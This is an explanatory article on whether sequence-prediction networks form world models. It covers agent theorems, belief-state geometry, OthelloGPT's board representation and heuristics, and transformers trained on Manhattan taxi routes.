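An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8. A goal with ten pushes has a depth of 21, with one subgoal for the opening action and two for each push. At that depth, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.20. With 1,000 pushes, the maximum falls to 0.02. Therefore, even an agent that fails often must reflect the transition probabilities accurately if its failure rate stays bounded on very long goals.

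Rare transitions are an exception. If the door falls off its hinges once in a thousand pushes, an agent that treats this as impossible will still predict a run of ten pushes correctly 99% of the time. The required model can therefore leave out unusual events, much as a next-token predictor loses little by ignoring rare states. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that an agent's world model need not capture everything in its environment.

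An agent whose goals are all one step away does not need a model. If the robot's only goal is to have the door open after its next action, it only has to know whether pushing or pulling works more often. The best choice is the same whether the success rates are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal one-step agent place no limits on any individual transition probability. In their proof, all the actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities.

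The theorem for longer goals depends heavily on which goals the agent can handle. Choosing between "at most six" and "more than six" is nearly the same as judging whether the door opens more than roughly 65% of the time. An agent that makes such choices well for every transition would almost have to contain information about how likely each transition is. The proof needs only a small set of these goals, but competence at other long tasks might not imply the same.

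Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, for goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. These agents planned with explicit models that they had learned from the data. The method had no access to those models, so the results are good evidence that it can recover a model from behaviour, but they do not test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

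The theorem also locates the model in the agent's policy, meaning its choices across all goals and histories, so a huge table of correct choices would satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that an agent uses the model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and proves that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model.

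### Does a pure predictor meet the conditions?

A network trained on next-token prediction resembles the one-step agent because its loss at each position depends only on the next token. But the one-step agent's behavior shows only which action it chose, while the predictor has to output accurate probabilities. If each token completely described the current state, a perfect predictor would output the process's transition probabilities. That would be a trivial kind of model, because anyone could read it directly from the output.

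The theorem about distant goals does not apply to such a predictor, because the predictor has no goals and its predictions during training don't affect what comes next. A language model further trained to carry out long tasks is closer to the agents in the theorem, but the theorem would apply only if the model succeeded reliably across a suitable range of goals.

Wentworth's conditions fit prediction better. Later tokens act as the second batch of data, since they determine which facts about the past turn out to matter. However, the requirement for a summary fits recurrent networks better than transformers. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a fixed number of values, so it must compress the past. A transformer can look back at every earlier token in its window, so it doesn't have to store everything useful in a single summary.

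### Working out a belief by hand

When the state is hidden, even a perfect predictor may not be able to determine it. It can at best assign a probability to each possible state and revise these probabilities with each new symbol. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) called this set of probabilities a belief state and looked for it in trained transformers.

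One of their examples is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and then repeats. Its hidden states are S₀, S₁ and S_R, depending on whether it is about to emit the 0, the 1 or the random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle gives each state a probability of 1/3. After seeing a symbol x, the observer updates the row of probabilities η to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

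Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one particular state to another, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the total probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the first symbol is 1. State S₀ could not have emitted it. S₁ always emits a 1 and then moves to S_R, so it contributes 1/3 to the new probability of S_R. S_R emits a 1 half the time and moves to S₀, so it contributes 1/6 to S₀. Dividing both by their total, 1/2, gives probabilities of 1/3 for S₀, zero for S₁ and 2/3 for S_R.

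If the next symbol is 0, it came either from S₀, which moves to S₁, or from S_R, which moves to S₀. Each case has probability 1/3, so the observer now gives S₀ and S₁ a probability of 1/2 each. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The third symbol is also equally likely to be 0 or 1 if the first two were 01, because the process must then be in S_R. The histories 10 and 01 therefore lead to the same prediction for the third symbol but different beliefs about the state. If the third symbol is 0, the fourth is certain to be 1 when the first two were 10, and 0 when they were 01. A predictor that had merged the two beliefs could only give each symbol a probability of 1/2, losing 0.69 nats on a symbol it could have predicted perfectly.

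### Recovering beliefs from activations

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 64 activations per position on Mess3, a process that has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. Every state can emit every letter, so an observer never becomes certain of the current state. The observer's belief about the state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each letter's update maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside itself. Repeated updates produce copies within copies, and the set of optimal beliefs forms a fractal.

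For every possible input, Shai and colleagues calculated the optimal belief b and recorded the activations a of the final layer. They then used linear regression to fit the map

b ≈ Wa + c,

where W is a matrix and c a constant vector. The points that this map produced closely reproduced the fractal. They did so again when the researchers fitted the map on only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also became clearer during training as the network's predictions improved.

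This is less surprising than it looks, because in Mess3 the correct probabilities for the next letter determine the belief through a few linear equations. Any accurate predictor must output enough information to draw the fractal. The linear map is still a real finding, because a transformer turns its last activations into probabilities with a nonlinear function. But Mess3 can't show that the network retains information irrelevant to the next letter.

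Another process in the same study can distinguish a network that tracks belief states from one that tracks only next-symbol predictions. The process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The regression could not recover these states well from any single layer, but it could from the activations of all the layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). Differences in the next-symbol predictions accounted for much less (R² = 0.31).

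The network had therefore kept distinctions that did not affect its immediate prediction. It had lost some of them by the final layer, where only the next symbol matters. Combining the layers gives the regression more activations, which makes a good fit easier, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than a clear map from one layer would be.

An earlier theorem shows that a recurrent network must keep all the information relevant to the entire future to predict as well as possible. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious. They cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the two-bit process perfectly without representing belief states linearly. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require the linear representation, though training tends to produce it. Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks trained on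 these processes.

Shai and colleagues did not test for a circuit that updates the beliefs, so the experiment did not establish how the networks compute them. They also used processes with only three to five hidden states. For language or a realistic board game, a full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network would have to compress them. The theory describes optimal prediction and does not specify what a network should leave out when its predictions are less than optimal. The disc-dropping game suggests that a network can leave out many distinctions with almost no loss of accuracy.

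### Exact states without step-by-step simulation

A network can track the state exactly without passing through every intermediate state in order. With the push-button lamp, it could combine eight entries in pairs and record whether each pair changes the lamp overall. Combining the pairs into fours and the fours into eight gives the right answer in three rounds instead of eight steps. Counting all the presses at once takes even fewer steps. The order of the moves doesn't affect the final board in the disc-dropping game either, so a network could count the discs in every column at the same time.

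In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied such shortcuts for finite automata. They proved that a transformer can often replace a long sequence of steps with far fewer parallel layers. For some automata, the number of layers does not depend on the length of the sequence. In experiments, transformers learned these shortcuts through ordinary gradient-based training.

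A researcher who looks for one activation that changes with every move could therefore miss an exact method of tracking the state. Some shortcuts, however, only work on records up to a certain length. Combining entries in pairs for three rounds covers eight entries, and ten rounds cover 1,024, so a transformer that uses this method will fail on records longer than its number of rounds allows.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined a task where a shortcut and a heuristic can work together. The network reads a series of rearrangements and has to give the final order of the objects. Li and colleagues found two procedures in language models. One combines neighbouring rearrangements in stages, as in the lamp example. The other first finds the parity of the final order, meaning whether producing that order takes an even or odd number of swaps, and then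 works out the rest in stages.

Three cups labelled A, B and C have six possible orders. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two cups gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. An even number of swaps can only produce ABC, BCA or CAB, so knowing the parity alone would raise the accuracy of a guess from one in six to one in three. Parity also takes little computation, because a transformer can compute it in a constant number of layers. The staged computation then has to choose among three orders instead of six.

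Li, Guo and Andreas distinguished the procedures by copying activations from a run on the original input into a run on a corrupted one and measuring how often this restored the correct answer. Half of the corrupted inputs have the same parity as the original, so restoring the other part of the state is enough to recover the answer. The rest need both parts. The procedure that begins with parity should therefore produce one region of the network where copying restores 50% of the accuracy and another where it restores all of it. A probe that detected only parity would reveal a rule that rules out only half of the possible orders, even if the network goes on to compute the exact order.

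## Othello: an accurate board assembled from many local rules

Knowing the board helps a great deal in predicting the next move in Othello, but barely helps in the disc-dropping game. Othello starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares. With rows lettered A to H from the top and columns numbered 1 to 8, Black holds D4 and E5 and White holds D5 and E4. A player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. For example, Black can open at C5, which traps D5 against E5. A player who cannot trap anything misses the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move, after at most 60 moves.

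As Freeborn points out, whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move. Suppose 30 squares are empty and 10 of them are legal moves, all equally likely. A predictor that uses only which squares are empty has a loss of ln 30 = 3.40 nats, and one that also uses the discs' colours has a loss of ln 10 = 2.30 nats. Using the colours therefore lowers the loss by 1.10 nats, almost fifty times the reduction from using the board in the disc-dropping game. Simple rules, such as that a legal move must touch an occupied square, can achieve part of this reduction, but next-token training on Othello clearly rewards a network for tracking the discs.

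### The first evidence for a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a transformer, now known as OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has 8 layers, 25 million parameters and 512 activations for each move in the record. Its input encodes moves as 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square except the central four, so nothing in the input indicates that B4 and C4 are neighbours. Because the moves were chosen at random, without strategy, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

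After training, the network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. They also trained a version on only about 140,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time.

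They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares. Discs occupy 47% of squares, so a probe that identified every empty square correctly and assigned colours to the discs at random would be wrong on about 23.5%. The linear probes had therefore recovered very little about the colours.

Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error rate to 1.7%. To check that the probe was not computing the board on its own, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose activations still carry some information about the moves. That probe got about 25% of squares wrong, so the trained network had evidently done most of the computation.

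To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe gave a different colour for one disc. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because the next layer otherwise restored the disc's original colour from information the edit had not touched. They then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves predicted and the legal moves missed, so each mistake counted twice. Measured against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

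The edits also worked on boards that no legal game can produce, cutting the errors from 2.59 to 0.06. No stored game could supply the right moves for such a board, so this is good evidence that the network works out legal moves from the discs it represents.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained why the linear probes had failed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. When they trained linear probes on the same network to identify whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), the probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

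The difference comes down to a multiplication. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let s be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Then the colour of the disc is

colour = m × s,

where +1 means black. No weighted sum of m and s gives their product, just as no weighted sum of the lamp's entries separates odd counts from even ones, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute it. The network's own coding makes sense in hindsight. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that codes discs as mine and yours can use one set of rules where black and white would call for two.

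This coding also makes the board easier to edit. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total of activations, and Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a vector to that total:

x′ = x + αp.

Here x is the vector of activations, p is the probe's direction for, say, "mine" on a particular square, and α sets the strength of the edit. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and cut errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

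The board is accurate but not perfect. An error rate of 0.4% per square means about one wrong square in every four boards, whereas the top prediction is illegal only once in 10,000 positions. Part of the gap arises because the top prediction only has to be one of several legal moves, and most squares don't affect whether that move is legal. Shortcuts may explain another part. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer from which they could read off the right legal moves. From about move 30, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the right board, and this happened more often as the game went on.

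Late in the game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. Simpler cues, such as whether an empty square is on the edge or among the player's own discs, may therefore often be enough to predict a legal move. The probes also became less accurate towards the end. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether these shortcuts make the network rely less on the board, or whether it learned them because it computes the board poorly at this stage. The network still used the board in the second half of the game, when edits to its board representation cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The researchers suggested that it contains several circuits for predicting legal moves.

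Later studies checked whether the board might be an artefact of the probes. In 2025, researchers retrained seven language models of different designs and sizes on Othello moves and aligned the models' internal representations with the layout of the board. They found the layout in all seven, but it covers only which squares are neighbours, not which discs are on them.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, removed the directions that their probe used for each square and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three options, so the network had no second linear copy of the position at that layer. In *MetaOthello* (2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato studied networks trained on games from mixed sets of rules. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in a second game almost as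 effectively as the second game's own probe. The networks therefore seem to use one representation of the board for several sets of rules.

### How the network works out who owns a disc

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Jennifer Lin and colleagues asked how the network gets from the moves to the board.

Telling empty squares from occupied ones is the easy part, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A transformer's attention heads copy information from earlier moves in the game record to the current one. Lin and colleagues found one head in the first layer that copies the square played on the second-to-last move, and another that copies the square played on the move before that. They conjectured that other heads cover older moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found that a linear probe could identify empty squares with 98.9% accuracy right after the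 first layer's attention heads.

Ownership is harder, since one move can turn over discs in eight directions and a disc can change hands many times. Each layer also has 2,048 neurons, units that compute a weighted sum of the activations and fire when the result is large enough. Lin and colleagues traced the following rule to one neuron in the second layer:

*If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as theirs.*

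"Theirs" refers to the player who has just taken A4. The four squares form a line down from the top edge, and D4 is a centre square, so it always has a disc on it. The new disc must have trapped at least one opposing disc, and when the squares below A4 are occupied, the trapped disc is likely to be in that column.

To check B4, the model uses a neuron in the first layer that suppresses the rule's neuron by default. Three attention heads switch this first-layer neuron off if B4 appears in the record before A4. If nobody has played at B4, the first-layer neuron stays on and the rule does not fire.

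The rule misfires when the move to A4 trapped discs in another direction and B4 or C4 still belongs to the other player. For example, if B4 already belonged to the player who took A4, nothing in the column can change hands, because trapped discs have to start right next to the new one. If C4 was mine, it stays mine, but the neuron still fires and pushes it towards "theirs". Lin and colleagues found that the network then takes longer to settle on the right owner but usually does so in later layers, where other rules outweigh the mistake.

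Linear probe readings fit this account. Through the first five layers, the network's estimate of who owns a square often rises and falls repeatedly before it settles, as we would expect if the network were adding up many rules that are each right most of the time.

The rule also covers just one line of squares. A programmer would write a single procedure that works on every line, but this neuron does nothing when the same arrangement appears one column to the right. If the rest of the board depends on similar rules, the network had to learn each of them separately.

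Lin and colleagues gave only this ownership rule as a worked example, so they extrapolated their claim about the whole board from it and from the probe readings. They presented the claim as a best guess because they could not rule out that the model also uses a single succinct algorithm.

### From the board to the legal moves

One can list all the local rules for legal moves in advance. A move is legal if, in at least one direction, a run of opposing discs ends at one of the player's own. From a corner there are three directions, and the run can be one to six discs long, so 18 patterns make a corner move legal. The patterns for all 64 squares add up to 1,036, the total Lin and colleagues report. That total includes 76 patterns for the four centre squares, which are full from the start, so only 960 can occur.

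Lin and colleagues found many neurons that each fire when the board contains any of a few patterns that make a particular move legal. They scored each neuron with F1, which reaches 1 only if the neuron fires on every board that contains one of its patterns and on no others. In layers 4 to 6, counting from 0, neurons with an F1 above 0.99 covered 75.2% of the patterns, and neurons with an F1 above 0.9 covered 90.6%. If these percentages are out of all 1,036 patterns, including those that cannot occur, the neurons covered 81% and 98% of the patterns that can.

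Switching off the pattern neurons had a much weaker effect than these scores suggest. In layers 3 to 6, it lowered the probability of the associated move by an average of 1.5% and changed the probability of other squares by 0.03%. Several neurons may share each pattern, or other mechanisms may contribute. In the last layer, switching them off raised the probability of the move by an average of 15%, so these neurons normally make legal moves less likely. Lin and colleagues attributed this to the random training games, in which every legal move is equally likely. Presumably, a move legal along three lines would otherwise score higher than a move legal along one.

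Other neurons, which Lin and colleagues called clock neurons, respond to how many moves the players have made and hardly at all to which ones. Corner moves are impossible in the opening and much more likely near the end, so the move number alone improves the predictions. An exact procedure would not need the move number, because the board already determines which moves are legal.

The error rate is also evidence against the network using an exact procedure. The network has 25 million parameters but still makes one illegal move in 10,000, while a simple Othello program makes none. Lin and colleagues suggested that the errors might occur in rare positions that the heuristics handle badly, but left this for others to investigate.

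### How much the rules explain

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that uses yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs it flipped to predict how strongly the neuron fires. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%).

This share may understate how many neurons follow rules, because each tree was limited to four tests in a row. A pattern with three trapped discs involves five squares (the empty one, the three trapped discs and the disc that closes the line), so a neuron that detects exactly this pattern would not fit neatly into a tree.

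When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but deleting the same neurons sharply reduced its performance. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

Singh and colleagues also tested individual patterns. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal and deleted the neurons whose rules matched one of them. They then compared positions containing only the targeted pattern with positions containing only the other. For the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block, the move's probability fell by more than 90% in 34.4% of the positions with the targeted pattern, compared with 7.9% of the others. The neurons were clearly tied to particular patterns, but in about two-thirds of the targeted positions the probability did not fall that far, and the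 researchers concluded that they were missing other mechanisms.

In 2025, Jim Maar described circuits that carry changes of ownership across the moves of a game and do not follow local rules. An earlier finding by Nanda and colleagues is consistent with this. The network represents which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted this feature for one disc and compared the network's predictions with a board on which that disc had not flipped, the errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. It is still unknown how much of the network's board representation comes from these circuits and how much from local rules like the one for A4.

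The representation is also more uniform than the rules. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg replaced the separate probes for each square with a single probe that combines a vector for the square with a vector for its contents. The vectors for "mine", "yours" and "empty" are the same everywhere on the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, fitted such a probe to OthelloGPT. It classified 99.2% of squares correctly, compared with 99.4% for separate linear probes, and used 58% as many parameters. So the representations of "mine" on different squares share some structure, although the rule for A4 does not carry over to the next column.

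### Why a tidier algorithm may not fit

A commenter on the report by Lin and colleagues argued that the bag of heuristics may be a consequence of the transformer design. The obvious algorithm for Othello updates a board after every move. To work out which discs the latest move flips, it needs to know who owned each disc on the previous board. The transformer computes that board only in its middle layers, and an earlier layer cannot use the output of a later one.

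Updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as the longest game has moves, as Nanda and colleagues also noted. That is 60 layers, and this network has 8. For example, if the board after move 20 is complete at layer 5, the network can update it for move 21 at layer 6, move 22 at layer 7 and move 23 at layer 8, but it has no layer left for move 24.

An early layer therefore has to work with a past that the network has only partly computed. The commenter suggested that in OthelloGPT, "partly computed" means probably true according to heuristics. Other arrangements are possible, such as computing the top half of the board before the bottom half, but they would waste capacity whenever play stayed in one half. The commenter also doubted that rules which apply anywhere on the board would be simpler in practice, because the network has to check every square in a single pass and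 would need a copy of each rule for every place it might apply. Another commenter thought OthelloGPT might already be close to the best its architecture allows.

This doesn't rule out an exact method that fits in the network. The lamp's shortcut of combining entries in pairs would cover 60 moves in six rounds, and the network has eight layers. But a single bit can record the effect of a series of button presses on the lamp, regardless of whether the lamp started on or off. The effect of a series of Othello moves depends on the discs already on the board, so a summary of the series would have to cover every board on which players might make those moves. It is hard to see how 512 activations could hold such a summary.

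Experiments with other networks could help explain why OthelloGPT assembles its board from local rules. A recurrent network can carry a finished board forward to the next move. If one trained on the same games also used local rules, the transformer's layers could not be the reason. Another commenter proposed training a narrower network on a smaller but highly varied set of games, to see whether it would switch to a compact algorithm. Lin and colleagues likewise suspected that OthelloGPT was too large for its task and had room for many heuristics that would not fit in a smaller network.

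### When the network breaks the rules

Cao and colleagues studied the network's mistakes by having it generate 1,000 games, drawing each move at random from its predicted probabilities. Of these games, 885 were legal throughout. At 58 generated moves per game, that is roughly one illegal move in 475, about twenty times the 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues measured. At that lower rate, more than 99% of the games would have been legal. Li and colleagues counted only the network's top prediction, whereas a random draw occasionally picks an illegal move to which the network gives a small probability.

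They also tested whether the network updates individual discs correctly. In each of 1,000 positions between moves 10 and 34, they compared a legal move that flipped exactly one disc with another that left that disc alone. The structured probe's reading of who owned the disc differed between the two moves by about 14 in log-odds, or a factor of roughly a million in the odds. The network therefore usually gets single captures right, whatever rules it uses.

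A move can be illegal because the square is occupied, because it traps nothing, or because it would be legal only for the other player. Although OthelloGPT never saw an illegal move in training, a linear probe could tell from its activations whether the latest move was legal with 89% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Cao and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no labelled examples, the distance the activations travel between one move and the next:

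d = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖.

Here z_t is the vector of activations after move t. The steps tend to be shorter than usual around an illegal move. A score based on these steps ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time. This rose to 75% when Cao and colleagues first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a large set. The signal is weak, and they did not test whether it affects the network's predictions.

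### Rivals, or answers to different questions

In OthelloGPT, the world model and the bag of heuristics are compatible, because the heuristics compute the board and then derive the legal moves from it. The heuristics for these two steps differ.

The rules for legal moves are local, but together they can be complete, because the 960 patterns spell out the definition of a legal move square by square. A network that detected each pattern accurately would apply the exact rule in parallel. The ownership rules are more heuristic, because a rule like the one for A4 is sometimes wrong and needs others to correct it.

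The edits on impossible boards are the most impressive evidence of generalisation, but they test only the step from the board to the moves. Li and colleagues wrote the changed disc directly into the activations, which bypassed the ownership rules. Testing those rules requires unusual games. Leaving out the C5 opening was a mild test of this kind. Vafa and colleagues used a harsher one, replacing a small share of the moves in a game with other legal moves. Unlike the network trained on random games, the one trained on championship games then produced mostly invalid games, and it often treated two move sequences that led to the same board as different states.

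Random play reaches many positions that good players avoid, so ownership rules that work only in sensible games would raise the training loss. Training on championship games did not penalize such rules. The championship network also had less than a hundredth as many games to learn from, so we cannot separate the effect of the games' variety from the effect of their number by comparing the two networks.

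## Taxi rides in Manhattan: an incoherent map, or a faithful one badly used

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on taxi routes. These networks allow a closer comparison between varied and efficient training data than the two Othello networks do. The routes were generated between the pickup and dropoff points of real Manhattan rides, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets (links from one intersection to the next). Each training sequence lists the starting intersection, the destination and the turns in between, followed by an end symbol. A turn is one of eight compass directions, such as N or SW. The sequence doesn't show which intersection each turn leads to, so the network has to infer the map. The state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

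Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on three sets of routes. The first contained 2.9 million shortest paths, the second 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, and the third 91 million random walks. To find the noisy paths, they randomly changed the lengths of the streets to imitate traffic, then took the shortest routes. On each set, they trained one transformer with 89 million parameters and another with 1.5 billion, and analysed whichever predicted new routes better. That was the smaller one for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two sets.

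All three networks did well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time. A linear probe identified the current intersection in 91% of cases for the network trained on shortest paths, 92% for noisy shortest paths and 99% for random walks. Given pairs of intersections not in its training data, the shortest-paths network found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

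### Compression and distinction

Checking whether a network's next moves are legal is a weak test of whether it tracks the state, as the disc-dropping game shows. Vafa and colleagues therefore used the Myhill-Nerode theorem to design two tests that compare longer continuations.

*Sequence compression* measures whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same state. Suppose two taxis leave the same corner for the same destination. One drives a block north and then a block east, and the other drives east first and then north. They reach the same corner, so any continuation that is legal for one is legal for the other. We sample a continuation from the network after the first route, say "east, north, end", and check whether the network also accepts each move after the second. Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if the network gives it a probability above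 1%. If "north" has a probability of 20% after the first route but 0.4% after the second, the pair fails.

*Sequence distinction* measures whether a network separates two different states. Suppose two taxis are at different corners. Both have the same legal next turns, north or east, but after driving a block north, only the first can turn west. The sequence "north, west" is therefore legal only for the first taxi.

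If four sequences separate the two corners in this way, and the network accepts three of them for the first taxi and rejects those three for the second, its recall is 3/4. The network may also draw false distinctions. If it accepts five sequences for the first taxi and rejects them for the second, but only three are actually legal for the first and illegal for the second, its precision is 3/5.

A network can pass one test and fail the other. The uniform predictor in the disc-dropping game accepts every continuation after every record, so it has a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of zero.

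Compression is also a severe test. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations for each pair of routes, and a pair fails if the network rejects even one move. With 40 moves per continuation, the network has to accept all 1,200. If it rejected one move in a thousand, independently at random, only 30% of pairs would pass. The network trained on random walks scored 100% when the test covered only the next move, but 50% when it covered complete continuations.

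### An impossible map

The table gives the scores Vafa and colleagues reported and the share of rides that remained valid when they replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
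| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Replacing just 1% of the turns made by the network trained on shortest paths reduced the share of valid rides from 99% to 69%. Its training routes average about 38 turns, so at that rate roughly a third of rides would contain at least one detour. The network therefore probably failed almost every time a detour forced it off its route. The network trained on random walks was much more robust. When random turns replaced half of its own, 97% of rides were valid, and when they replaced three quarters, 74% were. Replacing three quarters with the legal turns to which it assigned the lowest probability reduced the share to 51%.

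Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by this network's output. They sampled 6,400 rides between random pairs of intersections and wrote a program to trace them on the real map. Whenever a ride took a turn the real map did not allow, the program added whichever false street let it follow the rest of the ride for as long as possible. The resulting map contained streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

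To test whether a correct map with a few slips could produce the same picture, the researchers took valid rides and relabelled turns at random in 20% of them, which matched the share of the network's rides that were invalid. The map drawn from these rides looked much more like Manhattan than the network's did. The researchers concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

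The comparison rules out random slips, but a network could also lose track of the taxi's position. The network's next turns would then fit another part of the city, and the program would add a false street leading to wherever they fitted best. So a false street can come from a wrong map or from a correct map read at the wrong place, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

The same tests gave mixed results on other tasks. The Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements left one possible seating. But its compression score was only 0.21, because it often judged the same new statement differently after two lists of statements that allowed the same seatings and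 so left the puzzle in the same state. The highest compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores may not apply to current ones.

### Looking for the map inside the network

In September 2026, a preprint reached nearly the opposite verdict on the network trained on random walks. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its activations instead of drawing a map from its output. For each intersection v, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average:

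u_v = c_v − c̄.

This gives one direction in the activations for each intersection. They took the taxi's position to be the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, the method was at least 90% accurate on new rides for 99.6% of intersections. The result adds little to the earlier probe, which had already found the position 99% of the time. The more important question is whether the network uses this information.

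To test this, Beckmann and colleagues "teleported" the taxi. They chose rides in which the taxi was at an intersection X, one move from its destination, and edited the activations at layer 11 to represent another intersection T, also one move away:

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X.

Suppose the taxi is just south of its destination and needs to go north. If the network uses its represented position to choose turns, editing that position to just west of the destination should make it go east. In 200 such scenes, the network chose the right turn for the edited position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used random intersections. The edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94% of the 4,202 testable intersections.

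A map also has to represent where the streets lead. Beckmann and colleagues wrote the direction representing one intersection into the activations, gave the network a turn, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. They replaced the activations for the rest of the prompt with averages so that the result would not depend on a particular route. The correct next intersection ranked first among 4,516 candidates for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested, and in the top five for 93.3%.

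In a second test, linear probes used the model's activations to predict where each legal turn would lead, including turns the taxi did not take. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections they had not been trained on.

A faithful model differs less from a collection of local rules here than in Othello. One procedure covers every line on an Othello board, but a street map has to list which streets are one-way and where the grid breaks off. Even a perfect map of Manhattan therefore contains thousands of separate facts. A network that stores thousands of local associations may still have a faithful map, provided it can combine them along routes it has never seen.

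The network keeps a running estimate of the taxi's position. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the earlier positions from rides of 27 to 34 moves, they could read the current intersection with only 14.8% accuracy, down from 99.8%. Accuracy was 60.0% when they kept only the most recent earlier position and 91.7% when they kept the last six. Removing the representations of the earlier turns had almost no effect.

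The position can be read at layer 18 even after 60 moves, so the network must make some of these updates in parallel, much like the shortcuts in the lamp example. The experiments do not establish how it does this.

### A compass for choosing the next turn

To reach its destination, a taxi needs to know which way to head as well as which turns are legal. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network also represents the direction from the current intersection to the destination, as an angle in a two-dimensional plane within the activations. The median error of this "goal compass", as they called it, was 18 degrees, compared with the 90 degrees expected from random guessing.

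When the researchers set the compass to a direction of their choice, the taxi's path over the next 12 moves usually followed it closely. When they removed the compass, at least 99.5% of turns were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

Following the compass towards the destination usually works on a grid, but it can lead to a one-way street or a dead end that a planner with a map would avoid. The network therefore seems to combine an accurate map, which determines the legal turns, with a heuristic for choosing among them.

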